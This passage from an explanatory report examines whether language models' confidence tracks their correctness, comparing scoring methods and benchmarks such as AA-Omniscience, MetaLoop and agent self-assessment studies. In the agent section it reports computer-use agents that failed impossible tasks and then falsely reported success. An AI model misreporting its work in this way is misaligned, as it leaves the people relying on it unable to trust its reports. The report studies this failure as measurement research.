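All of Model A's comparisons are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B's right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. (Grading errors would quickly spoil this result. If a grader wrongly failed eight of Model B's 80 right answers, its AUROC would drop to 0.86.)

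| | Model A | Model B | Model B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows why Model B's fault is easy to repair. Anyone who grades a sample of its answers will notice that every answer given with 95% confidence is right and every answer given with 60% confidence is wrong. They can then read 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%, which reduces both the calibration error and the Brier score to zero without changing the model. The repair will last as long as later questions resemble the ones in the sample.

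Nothing similar works for Model A. It labels every answer 90%, so any replacement number would also apply to every answer. Since 90% is already the best single number, any other would be worse.

The Brier score gives credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, but it is a poor way to compare models of different accuracy. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on a large set of exam questions and measured how strongly different scores correlated with accuracy. The correlation was 95.5% for a version of the Brier score that covers all the answer options, and 20.1% for a measure closely related to calibration error. They recommend using calibration error instead. This removes most of the influence of accuracy, but Model A would still get a perfect score even though its confidence can't identify any of its mistakes.

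### Removing accuracy from the score

AUROC avoids that problem, but it tends to rise with a model's skill at the task, as signal detection theory shows. Researchers can control for this by adjusting the difficulty until everyone performs equally well, as in the contrast experiment described earlier. With language models, that would usually mean giving each model different questions, and any difference in AUROC could then come from the questions rather than the models' self-knowledge.

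#### The ratio of meta-d′ to d′

Psychologists usually calculate how good a person's confidence could have been, given their skill, instead, and compare that with how good it actually was. For a model that sorts sentences into positive and negative, the calculation has three steps.

1. Measure the model's skill, d′, from its answers. If it labels 84% of the positive sentences "positive" and 16% of the negative ones "positive", then d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.
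2. Imagine an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. Find the d′ that this observer would need in order to produce confidence as informative as the model's. That value is called meta-d′.
3. Divide meta-d′ by d′. The result, known as the M-ratio, is 1 if the model's confidence is as good as its skill allows.

In the earlier example, a d′ of 2 allowed an AUROC of about 0.80 and a d′ of 1 about 0.66. A model with a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.66 therefore has a meta-d′ of about 1 and an M-ratio of about 0.5. Fleming and Lau would interpret this to mean that half the evidence was lost between the answer and the confidence rating. Rahnev warns against drawing that conclusion automatically, because a mixture of difficulty levels, among other things, also affects the ratio.

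In one of their tasks, Servajean and Servajean had models detect whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence. GPT-5 was clearly better at this, with a d′ more than twice that of either DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508. But the differences in M-ratio were too small to settle whether they mattered in practice, so it was much less clear that GPT-5 made better use of its evidence when judging its answers.

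#### Why open questions don't fit

To calculate d′, researchers need two kinds of item, such as positive and negative sentences, and two possible responses. Questions like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" meet neither condition. They have countless possible answers, so there is no boundary between two options from which to measure the distance of the evidence.

Cacioli points out that if "right" and "wrong" are treated as the two kinds of item, and high and low confidence as the two responses, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their ratio then stays close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of Cacioli's study made this mistake, and the differences it found between models turned out to reflect the shape of their confidence distributions, not how efficiently they used their evidence.

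Dai and Wang also derive both quantities from confidence and correctness, so the same objection applies to their finding that a scale from 0 to 20 works best. The objection doesn't affect their finding about round numbers, which is based on a count.

Another solution is to rewrite the questions, as Wang and colleagues did by converting test questions into a two-choice form. They then calculated a score closely related to the M-ratio. In their tests this score varied by less than 1% of its average value, while AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score varied by between 26% and 73%. Stability is desirable if only the difficulty has changed, but a score can also be stable because it is insensitive to changes in self-knowledge. Rahnev's study checks for this by making some confidence ratings less accurate, which should lower a valid score. When Rahnev did this to 2% of people's confidence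 ratings, their average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98.

Converting the questions to a two-choice format also changes what the test can detect. With two options, a model that could tell its answer was wrong would pick the other one. Model B, which recognises all its mistakes, would therefore be impossible on such a test unless it received new information after answering. With an open question, a model can have good evidence that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one. People most need a warning in this situation, which a two-choice test leaves out.

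#### Information about correctness

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs no model of how people or machines make decisions. It asks how much uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the confidence. The uncertainty, or entropy, is measurable in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when a model is right half the time and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. The score is

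information about correctness ÷ entropy of correctness

Dayan works through the results of a person who judged which way a pattern tilted. The person was right on 855 of 998 trials, which gives an entropy of 0.593 bits. Of the 420 high-confidence answers, 415 were right, leaving 0.093 bits of uncertainty. Of the 578 low-confidence answers, 440 were right, leaving 0.793 bits. The weighted average is about 0.499 bits, so knowing the person's confidence removed 0.094 bits. Dividing this by 0.593 gives a score of about 0.16, meaning that confidence removed 16% of the uncertainty about whether the answers were right.

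Model A would score 0 on this measure and Model B would score 1. Relabelling Model B's confidence would not change its score, because the measure depends only on which answers share a label. It also works for any kind of question, which is why Cacioli adopted it for trivia.

This measure has technical weaknesses. Its result depends on how researchers divide confidence into levels. In one of Dayan's simulations, moving the boundaries between four levels raised the measured information from 0.10 to 0.12 bits, although the simulated person was the same. Small samples also make confidence look more informative than it is. Cacioli corrected for this by randomly shuffling the confidence figures 2,000 times and subtracting the information that appeared by chance.

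More seriously, the measure doesn't fully remove skill. Dividing by entropy adjusts for how much uncertainty there was to resolve, but not for how much evidence the model had to resolve it with. On a two-choice task, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 scores about 0.06, while one with a d′ of 2 scores about 0.19, even though both make perfect use of their evidence. Dayan's second version divides by the ideal observer's information instead, but this requires d′, which again limits the measure to two-choice tasks. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier's accuracy sets an upper and a lower limit on the information it can transmit.

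#### How independent are these measures?

Rahnev tested 17 measures on data from people doing two-choice visual tasks and found none that was ideal in every respect. Uncorrected measures depended heavily on how easy the task was. From the hardest to the easiest condition, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, did much better but slightly overcorrected, falling by 0.18 standard deviations. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected more, and the result fell by 0.58.

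The M-ratio was also unreliable from one day to the next. With 400 trials a day, the reliability of scores across days was only 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, this figure comes from a single group of 70 people.

Rahnev found no alternative clearly better than the M-ratio, so it remains a reasonable default, preferably alongside a measure that errs in the opposite direction. Knecht, Franz and Meyen reply in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* that the assessment left out measures like Dayan's, which they plan to put through the same tests. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) found that such measures correlate strongly with the M-ratio when people judge whether two photographs show the same face. That suggests they measure something similar, but they could also share some of its faults.

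All of this evidence comes from people, and Rahnev's comparison varied task difficulty for the same participants. Two language models may differ in training, knowledge and how they arrive at an answer, and a correction that works when an image is fainter may not account for those differences. In Cacioli's study, the more elaborate information measure ranked four models in the same order as plain AUROC. Until researchers have tested the corrections more thoroughly on models, the most trustworthy comparisons will be between models with similar accuracy on the same questions.

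### Scores based on abstention

Some tests need no confidence figure at all, because they let the model decline. Each question then has one of three results: right, wrong or declined. The net score subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

It runs from −100 to 100. Another score, which some developers call a hallucination rate, leaves out the right answers and asks how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined:

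wrong share = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)

The table applies to the two OpenAI models from the beginning of the report, to Models A and B, and to a model that refuses every question. Model A answers every question, and Model B declines whenever its confidence is 60%.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | 33% |
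| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Model B | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The wrong share means little without the number of right answers. A model that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%, the same as Model B, which recognises all its mistakes. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly, without declining any, scores 100%, the worst possible result.

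The net score gives Model B far more credit than the model that refuses everything, but it mixes self-knowledge with capability. Models A and B both score 80, Model A because it answers more questions correctly and Model B because it declines the questions it would get wrong. The net score also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, Model A would score 60 and Model B would still score 80. When most questions are very hard, a model can still do better by refusing everything, since that scores 0, which is higher than either OpenAI model's score.

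Researchers can prevent a model from raising its score by refusing questions if they fix the share of answers they score. Cacioli ranked each model's answers by token probability, kept the top half and measured their accuracy. Accuracy rose 26 percentage points for a Llama 3 model from Meta, from 48% to 74%, and 17 points for Gemma-2, from 63% to 80%. Gemma-2 was more accurate, but selecting answers by confidence helped it less. The gain also depends partly on accuracy, since a model that is right 95% of the time can improve by five points at most. Because the researchers choose the cut-off, the result shows how well confidence ranks the answers, but not whether the model would decline to answer at the right times.

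## Whether self-knowledge and capability come apart across models

Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where researchers can give many models the same questions and grade thousands of short answers.

### A factual test that lets models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot use search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident,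 and that declining is better than being wrong.

A separate model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grades give an accuracy figure, a hallucination rate and the net score described above. The hallucination rate is the wrong share from the previous section with partly correct answers added to the denominator.

Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, only three had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The table shows four of the 36. The accuracy figures and three of the hallucination rates are theirs. The other figures are calculations from their results.

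| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 are the most useful pair to compare because they got the same number of questions right, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. If the only difference were that GPT-5 guessed more often, some of its extra guesses should have been correct, and its accuracy should have been higher than Grok 4's. So either Grok 4 was better at identifying the questions it could answer, or it could have answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 but declined some of them.

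Haiku 4.5 had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but when it did answer, it was right 42% of the time, about as often as GPT-5. A user who saw only the answers would have had no reason to trust Haiku's more. This doesn't show that Haiku's self-knowledge is poor, because a model with little knowledge can reach 42% only by selecting well which questions to answer. How well Haiku selected is unknown, because nobody graded the answers it withheld.

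#### The standings in December 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In early December, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that the model got about 12% wrong and that the remaining 9% were refusals or partly correct answers. The most knowledgeable model on the list therefore gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it did not get right.

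In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reported in November that the Google model's rate of 4.2% was the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If Carbon got exactly 45% right, it got about 2% wrong, so about 95% of its definite answers were correct, compared with about 87% for Fable 5.2.

Carbon must be declining mostly questions it would get wrong. If it declined questions at random, it would have to be able to answer about 95% of the whole test correctly, because random refusals would not change its success rate on the rest. Even Fable 5.2 would reach only 88% if it could correctly answer every question it declined or got partly right. Carbon may, however, be choosing what to decline by recognising which questions are hard for any model.

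How well Carbon separates the questions it can answer from those it can't is much less certain. In the case where it gets 45% right and 2% wrong and declines 53%, we can estimate its AUROC by treating answering as high confidence and declining as low confidence. If it would have got every declined question wrong, its AUROC is about 0.98. If it would have got enough of them right to match Fable's 79% accuracy, its AUROC is about 0.73. The same hallucination rate could therefore come from excellent discrimination, or from fairly ordinary discrimination combined with a lot of caution.

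The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that accuracy on its test rises strongly with size among open-weight models, so LFM3-1.7B probably knows few of the answers. If it got 5% of the questions right, a rate of 8% would mean that it got 7.6% wrong, so most of its answers would be false. The low rate does show that a small model can decline most of what it doesn't know, as OpenAI argued with its Māori example, though a rule to decline nearly everything would have much the same effect.

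#### Changes in willingness to answer

Two successive Anthropic models show how much accuracy and hallucination rates can change when a model becomes readier to answer. On the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but had a higher hallucination rate, at 72.6% against 63.6%. As a share of all questions, 23.8% of the newer model's answers were wrong, against 22.0% for the older one. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the difference between right and wrong answers didn't change. This is consistent with it having attempted a few more questions on which its chances were even. The model may not have learned anything or become worse at judging what it knows, even though its accuracy and hallucination rate, each read alone, would suggest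 those changes.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis' general capability index at the time, but that its hallucination rate had risen to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure.

Jackson and colleagues also compared net scores with that general index, which then combined ten other tests, including mathematics, coding and reasoning. They concluded that a high position on the index does not consistently predict factual reliability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had poor net scores because they often answered wrongly. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that is weaker at general tasks, had a good net score. The comparison would be harder to interpret today because accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience now make up 15% of the index.

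AA-Omniscience gives good evidence that models with similar knowledge differ in how often they give false answers, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from self-knowledge and how much from caution.

### MetaLoop

In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested a broader range of metacognitive skills by giving seven tasks to 12 leading models and 460 people. The tasks cover monitoring one's own uncertainty, acting on it (for example by abstaining or changing strategy), and learning from feedback. They found that accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability, and that highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

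Their other results suggest one reason. Most of the models produced usable confidence but failed to act on it, and only one combined good calibration with sensible betting. If a score includes what a model does with its confidence, two models with equally accurate confidence can get very different scores, and the score will track accuracy less closely. The people in the study had a similar gap between judgement and action, but theirs came from an excessive fear of losses, whereas the models were overconfident. The one thing people did clearly better was notice when a question needed clarification.

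The published summary doesn't give the size of the correlation between accuracy and metacognitive ability. With only 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The finding is good evidence against a strong correlation, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Calibration and accuracy in 2024

Early evidence suggests that whether self-knowledge tracks capability across models depends on which part of self-knowledge one measures. In chat models, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation with accuracy was about 20% for calibration error and 95% for the Brier score. The pattern was the same in base models, which have had no training as chatbots (2.5% and 98.6%), and in image classifiers (about 15% and 98.5%).

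Ren and colleagues trace the difference to the part of the Brier score other than calibration, which is p(1 − p) minus resolution in the earlier formula and shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy. This part dominates the score. A model that is overconfident by ten percentage points on everything, which is rather serious, adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to its Brier score. Suppose two models each give the same confidence to every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. This part of the score is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, and the difference of 0.15 is fifteen times the amount added by the overconfidence.

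The 95% figure is therefore no evidence that self-knowledge comes with capability. The 20% figure is evidence that the two are separate, but only for calibration. Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models, so calibration seems to depend on how developers post-train a model as well as on what the model knows. They did not measure discrimination on its own.

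### Cacioli's four small models

Cacioli did measure discrimination separately, and at first appeared to find that the most accurate model had the poorest self-knowledge. The study covered four open models with between seven and nine billion parameters: two versions of Meta's Llama 3 (one trained to follow instructions and one base model), Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma-2. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The models answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less probable words, for a total of 224,000 answers. The study derived confidence from token probabilities, as described earlier.

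In the first two versions of the paper, ranking the models by self-knowledge gave the exact reverse of ranking them by accuracy (a rank correlation of −1.00). This happened because the grading program marked many correct answers wrong when they appeared within longer sentences. People checked 1,200 of the grades and found that the program had failed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models write longer answers.

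For the third version, in July 2026, Cacioli changed the program to accept any response that contained an accepted answer as an unbroken run of words. The table gives the TriviaQA results before and after the correction. Information is Dayan's measure from the previous section, the share of uncertainty about correctness that a model's confidence removes.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after | AUROC after |
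|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 29% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 33% | 21% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 28% | 26% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.0% | 62.7% | 14% | 15% | 0.76 |

Mistral changed most, going from the least accurate model with the most informative confidence to the second least accurate with the second least informative. The original correlation of −1.00 was also fragile, because Mistral was behind the Llama base model in accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. If those two had swapped places, the correlation would have been −0.80 even with the faulty grades.

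The corrected TriviaQA figures also give a correlation of −0.80. This is weak evidence, because four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower. A result like this would therefore occur one time in six even if self-knowledge and accuracy were unrelated. On Natural Questions the correlation was 0.00. Cacioli no longer claims that the two are inversely related.

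Much of the variation in self-knowledge remained. On TriviaQA, the Llama base model's confidence was still about twice as informative as Gemma-2's, a difference far too large to be chance with thousands of questions per model. Gemma-2 was 15 points more accurate, so greater accuracy did not bring better discrimination in this case. But the models rank differently on different question sets. Cacioli describes Gemma-2's confidence as the least informative on both sets, whereas the corrected figures for Natural Questions put Mistral lowest, at 8.5% against Gemma-2's 10.8%.

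Self-knowledge also varied by subject. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology. It was most informative on popular culture for three of them and on sport for the fourth. Gemma-2's confidence removed 28% of the uncertainty about its answers on popular culture but only 8% on science and technology. This gap was wider than the overall gap between the best and worst models. A model's average across subjects could therefore badly mislead someone choosing one for scientific questions.

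#### Temperature

Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate. But between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the informativeness of their confidence varied by only one to three percentage points in three of them. In the Llama base model, it varied by ten points, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

This shows that accuracy can change within a single model while discrimination stays the same. The separation is limited, because a higher temperature adds random slips without removing any knowledge from the model. A slip usually involves an improbable word, which both spoils the answer and lowers the confidence figure. This may be why the base model's errors became easier to spot.

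#### Quantisation

Developers often quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran the instruction-trained Llama 3 model on the same 3,000 questions in a compressed and a more precise format. AUROC ranked four subjects in the same order in both formats, with arts best and science worst. Under the M-ratio, which adjusts for skill, arts ranked last in one format and first in the other, and the two rankings were uncorrelated.

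The second result is more likely to reflect a failure of the M-ratio here than a rearrangement of the model's self-knowledge by compression. Cacioli has since rejected that measure for open questions, which these were, and the skill estimates it divides by were low and shifted between formats. The AUROC result is more believable, but it comes from one model, and in the more precise format the scores ranged only from 0.64 for the worst subject to 0.68 for the best.

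#### Limits of the four-model study

The corrected grades still contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers, about 18% of those that the new program rejected were correct, and this share was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others, so the order of closely ranked models could change again. The four models are also old and small, and all ran in compressed form. Other researchers can't simply repeat the study on leading models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

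### Has the same author's 20-model comparison been corrected?

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, which Cacioli published in April 2026, also describes the ranks for accuracy and self-knowledge as largely inverted. It seems not to have been corrected, and it still cites the perfect inversion among the four small models as independent support, though that result no longer holds. The grading fault probably doesn't affect the 20-model study, where models chose between fixed options, but that study's numbers don't show an inversion either.

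The battery has 524 items in six tasks. A typical item asks which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. The model answers, then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. On five of the tasks, the measure of self-knowledge is

withdrawal rate for wrong answers − withdrawal rate for right answers

A model scores zero if it keeps all of its answers or withdraws all of them. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it got every item right on four of the tasks.

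The case for an inversion, in which more accurate models have worse self-knowledge, rests on examples. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for self-knowledge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for self-knowledge. Other models don't fit the pattern. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, ranked low on both, at eighteenth and seventeenth. Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal measure was 0.16, and in the same paper Cacioli describes the two as approximately independent. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.56. Even among the 12 models whose ranks the paper lists side by side, the rank correlation works out to only −0.19.

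The measure is also unreliable for the strongest models because they make so few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first for self-knowledge, helped by a score of 93 percentage points on the task that includes the decimals question. It got 98% of the 88 items right, so it made two errors. The score is consistent with it withdrawing both errors and six of its 86 right answers. If it had kept one of the two errors, its score on the task would have fallen to 43 points and its average across the five tasks from 39 to 29, below three of the models it had beaten.

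Size didn't predict self-knowledge consistently. On the calibration task, scores rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, from 17 to 28 points, fell among the Qwen models, from 30 to 11, and stayed at 17 or 18 among the Gemma models. The largest Qwen model specialises in coding, so size isn't the only difference within that family, and each figure comes from a single run of 90 items. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that self-knowledge simply grows with model size.

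### Evidence that the two go together

The best evidence for a link between self-knowledge and capability comes from Li and Steyvers, who wanted to show that discrimination matters in its own right. They used data on 102 variants of older open models, including Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen, each of which had answered 10,000 multiple-choice questions about short passages. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave to the six options. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.84 across these variants and 0.90 across 20 variants of image classifiers tested on deliberately distorted photographs.

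Those figures are high compared with the correlations between ordinary capability benchmarks, which Ren and colleagues found to average 67.5%. Discrimination on this test followed accuracy more closely than one capability usually follows another, which gives some support to the view that self-knowledge is just part of capability.

Two features of the data make the correlation look stronger than it would be among the models people choose between today. The 102 variants come from only nine families and often differ only in size, prompt format or instruction tuning, so they are far from 102 independent cases. They also cover a wide range of ability. A model that is close to guessing among six options has almost no information about whether its answers are right, so its AUROC tends to be close to 0.5. Including such models raises the correlation.

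The link between capability and self-knowledge also depends on how confidence is measured. When confidence is taken from the same option probabilities that determine the answer, there is little chance that information in the model will be missing from the confidence score. Signal detection theory predicts a strong link in this case. The tests that found little or no link mostly asked models to decline to answer, bet on an answer or withdraw one. This adds a step where information can be lost and a model's tendency toward caution can affect the result.

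Even in this favourable setting, three Llama variants were exceptions, with low accuracy but high AUROCs. A correlation of 0.84 means that accuracy accounts for about 71% of the variation in discrimination.

### How much separation the evidence supports

The strong correlation in Li and Steyvers's data conflicts less with the weak ones elsewhere than it appears to, because a correlation shrinks when the models in a sample have similar accuracy. Suppose AUROC rises linearly with accuracy, with the same scatter at every level of accuracy. Among models whose accuracy had a quarter of the standard deviation in Li and Steyvers's sample, the correlation would fall from 0.84 to about 0.36. In a study of 12 or 20 leading models, a correlation that weak would usually be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

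On this reading, a large gap in accuracy is some reason to expect the stronger model to have better discrimination, at least when confidence comes from its probabilities. But people choosing an assistant are mostly comparing a few leading models with similar scores, and a lead of a few points is almost no reason to expect better discrimination.

Calibration looks more separate from capability than discrimination does. It had little correlation with accuracy even across the wide range of models that Ren and colleagues tested. Willingness to decline is even more separate. Carbon and Fable 5.2 are both among the strongest models available, but they differ by a factor of about 14 in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. The corrected evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that more accurate models have worse self-knowledge.

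The evidence is weakest on discrimination in the leading models, because the largest current test records answers only to the questions models chose to answer. Artificial Analysis could fill much of this gap by asking each model for its best guess on every question it declined and grading those guesses separately.

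## Whether agents know which tasks they can complete

A person who doubts a model's answer to a question can ignore it and lose very little. An agent, however, spends time and money before anyone sees a result, and it may delete files or send messages along the way. An estimate of whether the agent will succeed, made before it starts, lets a person give the job to someone else before any of this happens.

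*CURA* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer, using a check before each of about 360 tasks to decide whether the task was possible. The check caught 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and never refused a possible one. All 20 refusals together cost less than one average task, while the seven missed tasks each cost 2.8 times as much as a normal task and ended with the agent falsely reporting success. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often carried on when they lacked something the task required. Continuing until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

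*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tests whether agents notice when a task is impossible for anyone, such as refunding an order that doesn't exist. A task can also be possible but too hard for a particular agent. One model may be able to fix a difficult bug that another can't, so the agent has to estimate its own chances.

### Three experiments on advance estimates

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how accurately models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimate which tasks they can complete. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old.

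#### Short coding tasks

In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the problems in a separate step.

Every model predicted that it would solve more problems than it did. Most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve, but the more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than the weaker ones, and no less overconfident. Among Claude models, however, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too. This trend favours the view that self-knowledge comes with capability, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

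Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment and the next, because a model that can reason privately could solve the problem first and then report the result as a prediction. The models might have done better with reasoning on.

#### The contract game

In the second experiment, the model plays a contractor who receives nine offers in a row, each for one coding problem. It estimates its chance of success, then accepts or declines. An accepted contract pays $1 if the code passes every test and costs $1 if it doesn't. The model can see its earlier decisions and results, so it has a chance to learn from them.

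Half of the contracts are solvable and half are not. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, and each model played all of them. On average,

profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts everything earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel out. Declining everything or accepting half the offers at random also earns nothing. A model with perfect self-knowledge accepts exactly the tasks it can solve and earns 50 cents per contract.

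GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the beginning, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, but its AUROC didn't improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only slight gains in AUROC.

Profit could rise without better discrimination because these models could already tell, to some extent, which contracts they could complete, and at first they accepted too many of the doubtful ones. Suppose a model is confident about 40 contracts in 100, of which it can complete 30, and doubtful about the other 60, of which it can complete 20. If it accepts all 100, it gains $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only the 40, it gains $30 and loses $10, a net 20 cents for each contract offered. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases.

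The game also makes discrimination easier than it would be in practice. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from problems that either every model in their original line-up had solved or every one had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognising problems that are hard for models in general, without any information specific to itself.

#### Sensible decisions from inflated estimates

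A model could lose money in this game because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues compared each model's decisions with the chances of success it had stated. Someone who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. A more cautious player will require a higher chance. If a player with no winnings so far accepts only when the chance is above 60%, losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much to them as gaining one, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5.

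For each level of winnings, the researchers found the threshold of estimated success that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions, and every model was cautious. The models therefore made roughly rational decisions given what they believed, but they were too optimistic about their chances. A model that puts its chance at 85% is sensible to accept a contract, even though the contract is worth nothing on average if the real chance is 50%. Caution also explains why a small drop in estimated chances led some models to decline many more offers, since many of their estimates must have been just above the threshold.

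Barkan and colleagues also showed that each model's decisions fit a utility function that rises with profit, but this adds little because their method produces a rising function from any set of thresholds strictly between 0% and 100%. The better evidence is that the models kept to their thresholds, but each model wrote its estimate and decision in the same reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree.

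#### Estimates during longer tasks

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, of which the researchers could run 499. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, on each problem. After every call, each model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. Four models ran with reasoning switched on.

The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem, but only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on problems they would go on to solve, then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on the others. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures during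 the work. Models with reasoning switched on were no better than the rest, and models that solved more problems were generally no better at telling successes from failures. These results count against the idea that self-knowledge simply follows from capability.

Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison, so the results don't show whether a programmer would have judged the same tasks better.

### Judging the work before, during and after

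*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of the chance of success at different stages of work on 100 harder software problems. One copy of a model did the work, and another made the estimates. Before the work began, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished solution.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
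|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

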